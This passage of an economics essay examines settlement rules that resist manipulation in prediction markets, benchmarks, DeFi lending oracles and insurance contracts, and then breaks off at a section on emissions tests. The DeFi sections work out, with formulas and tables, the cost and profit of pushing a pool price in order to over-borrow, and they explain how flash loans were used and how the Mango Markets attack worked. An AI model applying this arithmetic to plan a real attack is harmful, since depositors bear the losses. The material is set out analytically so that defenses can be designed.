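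The extra order flow in undecided contracts also disappeared. In the earlier 79 days, the researchers' rule had flagged 921 wallets, which made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts. After the switch, only 323 of those wallets were still trading, and the group made about $8,000 on contracts with a burst of that kind. Although this is the most striking result, it isn't the most reliable, because the rule had picked the wallets for their profits, and some of that profit would have disappeared even without the switch.

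The averaging explains why the large bursts that still occurred stopped deciding the result. Publicity may have scared off some manipulators, and trading per contract had fallen from $35,600 to $22,600, which left less to win, but neither explains this change.

Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute. Order flow did rise slightly earlier in the minute, but no more in undecided contracts than in others. Almost certain winners still lost 9% of the time when very large net order flow over the whole minute ran against them, compared with 2% normally. News could also cause these losses, and no more money changed hands in these contracts than in others, so the evidence for continued manipulation is weak.

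Settling on an average price does bettors little harm. The contract no longer depends on Bitcoin's price at an exact moment, but few bettors can have needed that. Most results are now clear earlier, so the last ten seconds' share of trading fell from 6.7% to 1.0%. An average also lags behind a sudden crash, which matters much more to a blockchain lender than to these bettors.

### Prices that are expensive to distort

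Economists have studied the same problem for benchmarks, the published prices and rates that other contracts refer to. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) treats a benchmark as an estimate of an asset's true value, based on trades by people who may profit from distorting the estimate. Its main example is LIBOR, an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Contracts worth about $200 trillion depended on LIBOR, but the banks made very few of the loans it was supposed to describe. Traders at the banks emailed the colleagues who submitted the figures, asking for rates that suited their bets. Duffie and Stein point out that someone with a large enough position could profit from moving such a rate by 0.01 percentage points.

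A benchmark is therefore safer if the market behind it is large compared with the contracts that depend on it. The Bitcoin market is large compared with Polymarket's contracts over the full five minutes, but not over the last ten seconds.

In Duffie and Dworczak's model, a manipulator has to trade at a bad price to distort the benchmark, and she gains more the larger her financial stake in it. The benchmark should give almost no weight to small trades, because using them to distort it costs little. If traders can secretly split a large trade into small ones, the best simple averaging rule weights each trade by its size. The most accurate benchmark usually still allows some manipulation, because the weights that best discourage it can differ from those that make the best use of honest trades.

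Weighting prices by trade size would probably protect the five-minute contract less well than weighting them by time. If a $1.7 million push landed in a minute with $630,000 of other trading, a typical amount for Binance, it would make up 73% of a size-weighted average, compared with a sixth of a time-weighted one. The benchmark in the model uses only the price and size of each trade, so it can't give less weight to a last-moment burst.

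Another option is to count trades from more places. Until June 25, 2012, the Chicago Board of Trade set the daily settlement price of corn futures using only trades made on its trading floor in the final minute. In *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, Onur and Reiffen (2018) found that about 12% of the floor's daily trading took place in that minute, compared with 4.5% of electronic trading. The more futures a trader held, the more likely their closing trades on the floor were to be purchases, which would raise the value of their holdings. When the exchange began to include electronic trades, floor trading in the final minute dropped sharply and fewer closing price moves reversed the next morning. Counting trades from many exchanges didn't give the Bitcoin contract the same protection, because Chainlink already did this and the push on the price spread to all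 of them.

### The legal standard

US law requires every contract on a registered exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and CFTC staff restated this requirement for event contracts in March 2026. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind this standard. Their results suggest that the settlement rule matters more than the contract's subject, since the same bet on Bitcoin was easy to manipulate before August and much harder afterwards.

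Other exchanges already use safer rules. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on the average price over the last 30 or 60 seconds. In April 2026, the US securities regulator approved Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 index. These settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which pools many people's orders.

The standard applies to the contract, so a regulator can object to a weak settlement rule without proving that anyone meant to cheat. This helps when nobody can match the wallets to the Bitcoin trades. But "readily" doesn't specify how expensive manipulation has to be, and that depends on how much people bet. A sixty-second average that protects a contract with $20,000 of trading may not protect one with $20 million.

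## Blockchain lending and the price that sets the value of collateral

Blockchain lending programs pool people's deposits and lend to anyone who pledges enough collateral. A program that relies on a price can lose everything its depositors put in if someone manipulates that price, whereas pushing Bitcoin's price to win a five-minute contract makes the other bettors lose at most what they staked. In April 2022, lending programs held about 54% of the $75 billion in blockchain finance programs on Ethereum, according to a survey of the field by Werner, Perez and colleagues, also titled *SoK*.

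A borrower who pledges tokens worth $1,000 might be allowed to borrow $800. The lending program can't identify or sue him, so it relies on his wanting the tokens back. If their price falls too far, outsiders called liquidators can buy them at a discount and close the debt. The program gets the price from a data oracle.

Suppose the data oracle reports twice the true price. The borrower can now take $1,600 against tokens worth $1,000, and he does best by keeping the money and never coming back. Default pays whenever

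borrowing limit × quoted price > true price

If borrowers can take loans of up to 80% of their collateral's quoted value, a quoted price more than 25% too high lets them borrow more than the collateral is worth. They then gain more by keeping the loan than by repaying it to recover the collateral. The argument that borrowers will repay assumes they can't affect the price.

### What it costs to double a price

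Many small tokens trade on automated exchanges, programs that hold a pool of two assets and set the price by a formula. The most common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026, *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*).

Take a pool of 1 million tokens and $1 million. The price is the ratio of the two, $1. For the price to reach $2 with the product unchanged, the pool must hold $1,414,214 and 707,107 tokens. A buyer therefore pays in $414,214 and takes out 292,893 tokens, at an average of $1.41 each. If other traders then sell tokens to the pool until the price is back at $1, the buyer has lost $121,320. In general, multiplying the price by m in a pool that holds D dollars loses

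D × (√m + 1/√m − 2)

Against this loss, the manipulator gains 60 cents on each token he pledges at the false price of $2, because he borrows $1.60 and gives up a token worth $1. He breaks even when he pledges about 202,000 tokens. The table repeats the calculation for other prices, without trading fees.

| Price pushed to | Dollars paid in | Loss after the price returns | Gain per token pledged | Tokens needed to break even |
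|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | $118,000 | $12,500 | none | impossible |
| $1.50 | $225,000 | $41,000 | $0.20 | 206,000 |
| $2 | $414,000 | $121,000 | $0.60 | 202,000 |
| $10 | $2.16 million | $1.48 million | $7 | 211,000 |
| $100 | $9 million | $8.1 million | $79 | 103,000 |

The manipulator doesn't need to own any tokens beforehand. He can pledge all 292,893 tokens he buys while doubling the price and borrow $468,629, which is $54,000 more than he spent.

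The depositors bear the loss. Suppose they had put in $1 million and nobody else had borrowed. The first to withdraw would be paid in full from the remaining $531,000, and the rest would have claims backed by tokens worth 62.5 cents on the dollar. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, point out that these programs have no outside lender to fall back on, and that withdrawals stop once all the money is out on loan. Depositors can see this coming on the public ledger, which gives them a good reason to withdraw before others do.

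### Flash loans

Someone without the $414,000 can borrow it through a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid, with a fee, inside the same blockchain transaction. A transaction either completes in full or has no effect, so if the borrower fails to repay, the ledger never records the loan. The lender therefore takes no credit risk and has no reason to ask who is borrowing. People use flash loans legitimately to profit from price gaps between exchanges or to swap one kind of collateral for another.

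A flash loan removes two of the usual deterrents to manipulation. The manipulator needs no wealth, because the loan he takes against the false price repays the flash loan and leaves him the difference. He also risks almost nothing, because he can set the transaction to cancel if it would lose money, paying only a transaction fee. Nobody else can trade in the middle of his transaction, so if he already has other tokens to pledge, he can sell his purchases back to the pool first and reduce the $121,000 loss to the trading fees.

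Werner and colleagues classify weaknesses as technical or economic. A weakness is technical if an attacker can exploit it almost instantly and loses nothing if the attempt fails. It is economic if an attack takes time and costs the attacker money when it fails. A lender can close the technical gap completely by ignoring any price that exists only within a single transaction, but it can only make economic attacks more expensive.

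### Pushed prices and corrupted feeds

Doubling the price by buying tokens is outcome manipulation, like the late purchases of Bitcoin. Corrupting the price feed is record manipulation, because the program receives a price at which nobody traded. In April 2025, for example, KiloEx, a cryptocurrency futures exchange, lost about $7 million after an attacker wrote false prices into its system.

Fixes that stop attackers from tampering with a price feed do little against traders who manipulate the market price, and vice versa. Xiong and colleagues propose running the data source on secure hardware, so that nobody can alter a price on its way to the blockchain. That would protect against a break-in like the one at KiloEx, but not against a manipulator who has bought enough tokens to raise the market price, because the hardware would pass on the raised price unaltered.

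### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, with its own token, MNGO. On October 11, 2022, a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, funded two accounts on it with about $5 million each. One account sold the other roughly 480 million MNGO perpetual futures, which follow the token's price and never expire, at just under 4 cents each. Since he held both sides of the trade, he couldn't gain or lose overall from a change in the price. But Mango counted the buying account's paper profit as collateral, so every 10-cent rise in MNGO gave that account another $48 million to borrow against. The matching loss fell on the other account, which he could abandon.

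He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied Mango's data oracle. Few people traded the token, and its price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour. He borrowed about $110 million worth of other cryptocurrencies against the paper profit, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The price soon collapsed, leaving the platform's users with the debt. The loss equals more than a quarter of what blockchain finance programs lost to manipulated data oracles in all of 2022.

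Eisenberg's attack used no flash loan and was risky. He had to use his own money and keep the price of MNGO high long enough to borrow, while anyone holding the token could have sold to him. It was an economic attack in Werner and colleagues' sense, so a rule against using prices that last for only one transaction would not have stopped it.

MNGO holders voted on how Mango ran, including how to settle the dispute over the money. Eisenberg first proposed his own terms and voted for them with tokens he had taken from the platform, but the proposal failed. Days later the holders approved another, under which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest, and the organisation agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation. He then identified himself publicly and defended what he had done as legal. The deal was reasonable for depositors who might otherwise have got nothing back, but it also showed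 future manipulators that they might have to return only about 60% of what they took.

### What the courts made of it

The vote did not bind prosecutors, and the authorities arrested Eisenberg that December. At his New York trial in April 2024, his lawyers called the operation a "successful, legal trading strategy" and argued that he broke no law because Mango allowed the trades, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. Prosecutors answered that pumping the price higher let him steal more. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud.

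Wire fraud requires a deception, and it was hard to say whom Eisenberg had deceived. In Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024), a lawyer outside the case said, "He didn't even lie to the machine." The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, agreed and acquitted him on that charge in May 2025. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" obliged anyone to repay. Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, because the platform measured it automatically.

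The judge also threw out the two commodities convictions, in this case because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. That left them free to consider a new trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes. The ruling therefore did not hold that it is lawful to push up a token's price in order to borrow against it, a limit the law firm WilmerHale points out in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). Mango's code could help define what its users had a right to expect of each other, but it had no bearing on whether his purchases on other exchanges were legal.

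Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal and filed their brief on December 22, 2025. They argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a minimum level of collateral until they repaid. They also compared cheating the platform to cheating the software banks use to approve loans, which is understood to be illegal. The user guide is their best point because it weakens the claim that borrowers had promised nothing, but it does less to answer the finding that the collateral had the value the platform measured.

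In a second case in the same court, prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking $25 million from other traders' bots in 12 seconds by exploiting a software bug. The brothers' lawyers pointed to Eisenberg's acquittal, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that a different judge acquitted them on November 16, 2026, because prosecutors had shown no material misrepresentation, and observed that the trades did not take place on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

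Both rulings make it harder to prosecute someone for fraud for moving a price by trading than for corrupting a price feed, which plainly involves supplying a false number. They also suggest a simple fix, which is for lenders to publish terms that require borrowers to repay and forbid them to manipulate prices. Such terms would raise the expected penalty for someone like Eisenberg, who publicly acknowledged what he did, but not for a borrower nobody can identify.

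### Prices from several sources

Taking the median of several prices works well against a corrupted feed. Xiong and colleagues cite a study by Eshghie and colleagues of seven real attacks, which most often targeted the stage where the data oracle determines the value it will use. Seven cases are a small sample, but they suggest that how a data oracle combines its reports deserves as much attention as the reports themselves.

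Using the median of several prices makes it more costly to push the price but doesn't prevent it. If three pools like the one above each supply a price, the manipulator has to push two of them, so his loss doubles to about $243,000 and he needs to pledge 404,000 tokens instead of 202,000. Mango's data oracle drew on several exchanges, and Eisenberg bought on them. Adding sources helps a great deal when a token has many large, separate markets, but much less when all its markets together are small.

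### Averaging over time

The lender can also use an average price over, say, 30 minutes. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so such an average covers 150 blocks. A flash loan is then useless, because the borrower has to repay it before any time has passed. If a manipulator multiplies the price by m for one block out of n, the average rises to

1 + (m − 1)/n

times its old value. To double the average with a single push, he has to raise the price 151-fold, which by the earlier formula loses him $10.4 million. He would have to pledge 17 million tokens to get that back, when the pool holds only one million.

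The manipulator could instead hold the price at $2 for the full half hour. If others trade it back after every block, this costs 150 × $121,320, or $18.2 million. Pushing the price much higher for a single block is cheaper, because the loss in a constant-product pool grows only with the square root of a large price multiple. This is the opposite of what seemed likely for the Bitcoin contract. To prevent such one-block pushes, some exchanges average the logarithm of the price. Doubling the resulting average price with a single block would require multiplying the price by 2^150, so the manipulator would again have to hold it at $2 for the full half hour, at a cost of $18.2 million.

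Both figures hold only if other traders get to sell to the manipulator. Whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions, and Werner and colleagues note that others can bribe them to change it. A manipulator who could guarantee that his trade came first in the next block would sell his tokens back to the pool and recover most of his loss. Attacking an average would then cost him closer to what he pays to trade first.

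The lag in an average can also cost a lender money. Suppose the token's true price suddenly halves to 50 cents. The 30-minute average is still almost $1, so anyone can buy a token for 50 cents, pledge it and borrow 80 cents. This stays profitable until the average has fallen to 62.5 cents, which takes 22.5 minutes. The depositors lose money just as they would from manipulation, even though nobody has manipulated the price. Averaging over a shorter period closes this gap sooner but makes the average cheaper to manipulate.

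There is less evidence on how well averages protect lenders than on how well they protect Polymarket's five-minute contract. Xiong and colleagues simulated attacks on a system that combined averaging with an adaptive circuit breaker and other protections, which together cut the price deviation from 55.56% to under 5%. If the deviation is upwards and the lender has an 80% limit, a borrower who defaults gains 24 cents per dollar of collateral at the lender's expense in the first case and loses at least 16 cents in the second. But the simulation doesn't separate the effect of the average from that of the breaker, and it doesn't include attackers who look for ways around them.

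### Limits on loans and sudden price moves

A lender can also limit how much a manipulator could steal by capping either the number of tokens it accepts as collateral or the dollars it lends against them. The cap on tokens is weaker. In the example, if the program accepts at most 150,000 tokens, doubling the price is no longer profitable, but pushing it to $100 is. With a cap on dollars, no price increase of any size is profitable if total loans against the token stay below about $247,000, roughly a quarter of the dollars in the pool. This holds only if the manipulator can't avoid his trading loss, so the program still has to ignore prices that last for only one transaction.

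The limit has to change with the size of the market. If half the money leaves the pool, the safe amount falls to about $124,000. Zbandut and Goldstein observe that lending programs typically delay changes to their settings, which protects depositors from a rogue operator but means that nobody can lower a limit during an attack. The limits also mean that honest owners of small tokens can borrow little or nothing.

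Newer versions of Aave and Compound, two large lending programs, cap how much of each asset they accept. According to Zbandut and Goldstein's summary, Iftikhar, Wei and colleagues found that a 1% rise in liquidations was associated with a 0.01% fall in the value held by the program in the older versions and a 0.07% rise in the newer ones. This is encouraging about ordinary price falls, but the study did not measure manipulation. The newer versions also ran on a faster and cheaper network, which may explain some of the difference.

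A circuit breaker suspends activity when a price moves too far too fast. Mango's operators paused the platform, but only in response to the attack. An automatic breaker could have blocked new loans against MNGO well before its price had risen tenfold. It would also block them during a genuine rally, and a prankster could trigger it cheaply, since raising the price by 25% in the pool above costs $12,500. These drawbacks are tolerable if the breaker stops only new loans. A breaker that also stops liquidations would prevent the lender from selling collateral during a crash, when it most needs to.

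## Insurance contracts when a loss can be falsified

A blockchain lender that caps its loans against a token accepts that someone may fake the token's price and makes sure that doing so would be unprofitable. Insurance economists similarly allow for falsification when they design a contract. A driver knows what a crash cost her, but the insurer sees only the evidence she presents, and she can make the loss look larger. The contract's designer estimates how much exaggerating the loss would cost her and looks for the best policy given that cost.

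If a policyholder can claim any loss at no cost and the insurer has no other evidence, the payment can't depend on her claim, because everyone would claim whichever loss paid the most. In other models, people can withhold evidence but not forge it. The owner of a stolen $4,000 ring can show or withhold her receipt, but she can't produce one for a $10,000 ring, so the insurer can safely pay whatever loss she proves. Costly falsification lies between these two cases. The policyholder can forge evidence, but at a cost that rises with the size of the distortion.

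The insurer can also pay to find out the truth. This approach grew out of Robert Townsend's work in 1979. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) treats costly verification and costly falsification as the field's two main approaches. Suppose an investigator can determine the true size of any loss for $500. The insurer could pay nothing on losses below $1,000, investigate every larger claim, and pay the true loss minus $1,000. Nobody would gain by lying, but the insurer would spend $500 on each honest claim above the deductible. It could save money by checking one claim in ten at random, but would then need a fine of more than $27,000 to deter someone from adding $3,000 to a claim. Neither method works if the investigator can't find the truth, as with a sore neck that doesn't show on an X-ray.

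### Thirty cents to fake a dollar

Suppose an insured driver can fake each extra dollar of loss for 30 cents, however many she has already faked. If the policy pays 50 cents per dollar of reported loss, she makes 20 cents on every fake dollar and fakes as many as the policy allows. To remove this incentive, the insurer can raise its payment by at most 30 cents for each extra dollar of reported loss, so she bears at least 70 cents of each extra dollar she really loses.

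The insurer can add a fixed sum if it can at least confirm that there was a crash. Suppose crashes cost $2,000, $10,000 or $18,000 with equal probability, and the policy pays $7,000 plus 30% of the reported loss.

| True loss | Payment | Driver's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $7,600 | $5,600 ahead |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | even |
| $18,000 | $12,400 | $5,600 short |

A flat payment of $10,000 would have left her either $8,000 ahead or $8,000 short, so the policy removes 30% of the risk. The policy protects the insurer against record manipulation but makes outcome manipulation profitable, because she can gain by having a small crash on purpose. If the insurer dropped the fixed sum, small crashes would no longer be profitable, but a driver who lost $18,000 would get only $5,400.

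The insurer could instead pay more per dollar and put up with the faking, but when faking costs the same for every dollar this is never worthwhile. Suppose it pays half of the reported loss, up to a reported loss of $30,000. Everyone who crashes then reports $30,000 and collects $15,000. A driver whose true loss is x spends 0.3 × (30,000 − x) on faking and keeps

15,000 − 0.3 × (30,000 − x) = 6,000 + 0.3x

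The insurer could instead pay her $6,000 + 0.3x. She would keep the same amount, and on a $10,000 loss the insurer would save the $6,000 she would have spent on faking. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, proves the same result for entrepreneurs who secretly borrow to inflate their reported profits. If the cost of manipulation is linear, the best contract gives them no reason to manipulate, whatever the distribution of profits.

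*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) is an early general treatment. A risk-averse party has an uncertain endowment, such as a harvest, which it can falsify at a cost, and it shares the risk with a risk-neutral party, such as an insurer. For a broad class of cost functions, the best contract that induces no falsification sets a payment to the insurer that is flat over a range of low endowments and then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of endowment. Full insurance would require the payment to rise dollar for dollar, so the risk-averse party keeps some of the risk, as the driver does.

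### When small lies are almost free

Padding rarely costs the same for every dollar. Rounding up a repair estimate by $50 costs almost nothing, but inventing $10,000 of medical treatment may require a dishonest doctor. Suppose that adding z dollars to a loss costs

z² / 20,000

which is 5 cents for $32, $50 for $1,000 and $5,000 for $10,000. If the policy pays a share s of the reported loss, the driver keeps adding until the next dollar would cost her s to fake, which happens at z = 10,000s. The first invented dollar costs almost nothing, so she gains from some padding whenever s is above zero. Only a completely flat payment keeps her honest.

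A flat payment also leaves her with all the risk. Suppose she would pay $2,100 to remove it, and that this amount is proportional to the square of the share she still bears, a common approximation.

| Share of reported loss paid | Padding per claim | Spent on faking | Cost of remaining risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $50 | $1,701 | $1,751 |
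| 30% | $3,000 | $450 | $1,029 | $1,479 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $1,250 | $525 | $1,775 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

Under the best policy, the insurer pays about 30% of the amount claimed and accepts $3,000 of padding on every claim. It expects this padding and reduces the fixed part of the payment by $900 to offset it. This mainly hurts people who refuse to lie. An honest driver with the same loss as her neighbours receives $900 less than they do but saves the $450 they each spent on faking, so she ends up $450 worse off.

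*Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995) finds that costly distortion can be part of an equilibrium, and *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) applies the idea to insurance fraud. The same problem affects executive pay. According to Lauzier's summary of work by Keith Crocker and Joel Slemrod, when small lies cost little, only flat pay prevents all manipulation of profits, and flat pay gives the executive no reason to work.

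The model also implies that insurers should pay less per extra dollar claimed where exaggeration is easier, even to claimants who are telling the truth. If padding cost half as much in the example, the best share to pay would fall from about 30% to 17%.

### What insurers pay for sprains

The economists Keith Crocker and Sharon Tennyson tested this prediction on injury claims from car accidents. They used a 1987 survey in which 34 insurers reported the claims they had closed over two weeks, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Study* (2002). They left out states with no-fault insurance, where injured people claim mainly from their own insurer, and analysed about 13,000 claims against the other driver's insurer. About three-quarters of these involved a sprain, which is hard for a doctor to confirm, and roughly a third included lost wages, which a claimant can increase by staying off work.

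The table gives the results from the University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*. The total includes general damages (compensation for pain and suffering).

| Type of claim | Paid towards each extra dollar of financial loss claimed | Rise in total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sprain | $0.71 | $1.02 |
| Other injury | $0.78 | $1.54 |
| With lost wages | $0.71 | $1.03 |
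| Without lost wages | $0.80 | $1.60 |

On these averages, someone with a sprain who paid for $1,000 of unnecessary treatment would get back about $1,020, which is hardly worth the trouble. Someone with a fracture would get back $1,540 for the same spending, but a fracture is much harder to invent. Even with a sprain, someone who can fake a dollar of loss for much less than a dollar has a strong reason to do so.

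All four gaps are in the direction the theory predicts. The gaps in total payment are weaker evidence than they look, because fractures may cause more pain per dollar of medical bills, and insurers would then pay more for them even if nobody cheated. The gaps in payment for financial losses avoid this problem but are much smaller, at 7 and 9 cents. Insurers may also pay less for sprains and lost wages because these are harder to prove in court. Crocker and Tennyson report that their findings hold up under alternative interpretations.

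*Deterring Fraud* (Loughran 2005) examined more than 17,000 closed injury claims and found that insurers paid proportionally less for pain and suffering when the claimed financial losses were higher than expected. This comes closer to testing deterrence than a comparison of injury types alone, because it concerns unusually large claims. However, a person can have unusually large bills for honest reasons, and no study of settlements has data on the true losses.

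A 2004 study co-written by Richard Derrig, of the Automobile Insurers Bureau of Massachusetts, separates the effect of suspected fraud on payments from the effect of injury type. For strains and sprains, insurers paid less for pain and suffering relative to financial losses even when they did not suspect fraud. This is consistent with an effort to discourage exaggeration in all claims for such injuries. Strong suspicion could lower the total payment by as much as 24%.

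Insurers that underpay claims may be sued. Some US states treat an insurer's bad faith in settling a claim as a separate legal wrong, for which it can owe extra damages. *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for “Bad Faith” Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) uses the fact that states adopted such rules at different times to study their effect on claims from accidents between 1972 and 1997. The rules increased settlements and made underpayment less likely. Insurers therefore adjust to the cost of paying too little, as Crocker and Tennyson's model assumes. These results don't show whether claimants exaggerated more after the rules came in, which matters for deciding whether the rules were a good idea.

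### Policies that let some people lie

When small lies cost almost nothing, the only honest policy was a flat one. An insurer may also do better by tolerating falsification when small lies cost something and honest policies can distinguish between losses. Suppose minor, moderate and severe injuries are equally common. Faking papers to make an injury look one grade worse costs $1,000, and making it look two grades worse costs $9,000.

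To keep claims honest, a policy can pay at most $1,000 more for each higher grade of injury, so it can pay at most $2,000 more for a severe injury than for a minor one. The table compares two policies within this limit with one that pays $12,000 for papers showing a severe injury and $4,000 for any other papers.

| Injury | True loss | Honest policy, low payments | Honest policy, high payments | Policy that tolerates faking |
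|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $4,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Moderate | $8,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 | $12,000, minus $1,000 for faking |
| Severe | $12,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Average paid by insurer | | $5,000 | $11,000 | $9,333 |

Under the tolerant policy, people with moderate injuries pass them off as severe. People with minor injuries don't, because they would have to spend $9,000 to gain $8,000. Moderately and severely injured people end up with as much money as they would under the honest policy with high payments. The insurer saves the $6,000 windfall it would have paid to each person with a minor injury, and pays $1,000 more to each person with a moderate one.

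An information rent is money that the principal gives up to the agent because the agent could profitably lie. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare conclude that falsification, though wasteful, can benefit the principal by reducing these rents. Lacker and Weinberg likewise find that the best contract may require some falsification, though none at the highest endowments. They also give simple conditions under which the best contract involves no falsification.

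The example depends on faking two grades costing more than twice as much as faking one. If faking two grades cost only $2,000, then under the tolerant policy people with minor injuries would also claim severe ones and would keep $10,000. The honest policy with high payments would then leave everyone with the same amount and save the money spent on faking, as in the 30-cent example.

Lauzier similarly concludes that an entrepreneur's manipulation can be worth tolerating even if every dollar of inflated profit costs her at least a dollar. A large bonus for high profits may persuade her to work hard. It also tempts her to fake high profits when they are moderate, but if hard work makes moderate profits rare, she seldom wastes money on faking. Lauzier notes the uncomfortable implication that a well-functioning economy would contain some fraud. The financier in this model knows the entrepreneur's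 incentives and allows for them, but outsiders who trust the company's accounts could lose money, and the model doesn't include their losses.

### Why the revelation principle fails here

The revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only honest mechanisms, fails in an extreme version of the injury example. Suppose anyone can exaggerate an injury by one grade for free, but nobody can exaggerate by two. The insurer wants to pay $4,000 for minor injuries and $12,000 for both moderate and severe ones.

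An insurer can pay $12,000 to people with moderate injuries, without also paying it to people with minor injuries, by requiring papers that show a severe injury. This works because only the minor injuries are too slight for people to fake such papers. No policy can achieve the same result while getting everyone to submit honest papers, because it would have to pay $12,000 for papers showing a moderate injury, and people with minor injuries would fake those.

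The usual proof of the revelation principle, in which a mediator lies on everyone's behalf, works when everyone can tell the same lies. But if people can exaggerate an injury by only one grade, and the mediator treats truthful claims of moderate injury as severe, then people with minor injuries can fake moderate ones and be treated as severe too, although they could not have faked severe injuries directly. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont pointed out in 1986 that the principle can fail in this way. They also showed that it holds under a condition called nested range, which requires that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

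*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) restores a version of the revelation principle by separating what people say from the evidence they submit. A job applicant, for example, can easily list a degree on a CV, but showing the certificate is a separate step, and forging one takes effort. The designer can treat that step as an action, like working hard, and use the version of the principle that Myerson proved in 1982 for agents who both report information and take actions.

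In the injury example, each claimant reports their injury to a mediator in confidence. The mediator then tells people with moderate injuries to submit papers showing severe ones, and pays them $12,000 if they do. Someone with a minor injury who claimed to have a moderate one would get the same instruction but couldn't follow it. Everyone tells the mediator the truth and follows the instructions, although some of the papers are false.

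The restored principle guarantees less than the original. A designer can still limit the search to mechanisms in which people report truthfully, but has to work out which false evidence to request, and from whom. The best mechanism may choose at random which evidence a person should submit. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the designer doesn't need the confidential report when the instructions aren't random and the decision is yes or no. The designer can instead publish a rule that depends only on the evidence and let people decide what to submit.

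A published rule that pays generously only for severe injuries can encourage customers to forge medical papers. It favours people who are good at forging or don't mind lying. An insurer that cares about fairness might therefore prefer a policy that leaves no reason to falsify, even if it costs more.

### Evidence from more than one party

When two parties know the truth, the principal can check one against the other. In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) study this when the parties can have hard evidence. In their example, a government will allow a development project if the environmental threat is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and cancel it if the threat is high. A developer and an environmental group both know that the threat is medium, but the developer wants the government to think it is low and the group wants the government to think it is high.

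The developer's preferred lie is that the threat is low, and only the developer has the evidence to disprove it. Nobody can disprove the claim that the threat is high, but both parties could prove it if it were true, so a lack of proof shows that it is false.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that two informed parties are enough for the government to make the right decision in every equilibrium, provided that the available evidence differs between any two situations that call for different decisions. The difference can be slight, and only one party's evidence needs to differ. The mechanism relies on payments and fines that never occur if everyone behaves as intended. It also works when presenting evidence is costly, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on the cost.

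A lack of proof tells the principal much less if honest people sometimes have none. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, give the example of a lawsuit in which the damages are low, medium or high. Both sides know the true level, and only the plaintiff may have evidence. She has a document ruling out low damages 60% of the time if they are medium, and 40% of the time if they are high. A plaintiff with medium damages can claim high ones and withhold the document a third of the time she has it. The court then sees it with probability

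0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4

exactly as it would if her claim were true. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception, and prove that no mechanism can defeat it without relying on knowledge of what the parties want.

A small change in the evidence is enough to make the deception impossible. Suppose a plaintiff with high damages has conclusive proof of them 10% of the time, and one with medium damages never does. The court still can't disprove a false claim of high damages, but it can offer the defendant a bet that pays him $1 if the plaintiff produces no conclusive proof and costs him $10 if she does. If the damages are high and she submits all her evidence, he expects to lose 10 cents. If they are medium, he is certain to win $1. He therefore takes the bet only if he knows her claim is false.

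The court can also ask the defendant to forecast the plaintiff's evidence and pay him according to a strictly proper scoring rule. If she submits everything she has, his best forecast reveals the true level of damages, and the court can fine her if her claim implies different odds from his forecast. Another payment cancels the score when both are honest, so the forecast then costs the court nothing. The scoring rule's main assumption is plausible here, since the defendant normally can't change what evidence the plaintiff has. That assumption would fail if he could destroy her documents or pay a witness to disappear.

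Fining only the lies that evidence disproves could require very large fines. If a lie gains someone $6,000 and evidence exposes it one time in ten, the fine has to be at least $60,000 to deter it. Banerjee and Chen avoid this by asking each party to forecast whether the other will disprove the agreed account. A forecast that this might happen triggers rewards for submitting all the evidence, which sets off the other checks. They present the full mechanism to establish what is possible in principle, not as a practical procedure.

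These methods would be most useful to an insurer when someone other than the claimant knows the size of the loss. In a car crash, the other driver may know how hard the cars hit each other, but not whether the claimant's neck still hurts a month later. If the two drivers staged the crash together, both know it, but they have the same reason to lie, and the proofs assume that each party acts alone.

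## Emissions tests and other scores that the tested party can falsify

An insurer can respond to falsified evidence by changing how much it pays, but a regulator deciding whether a car may go on sale can only approve or reject it, usually based on a test whose result the manufacturer can influence.

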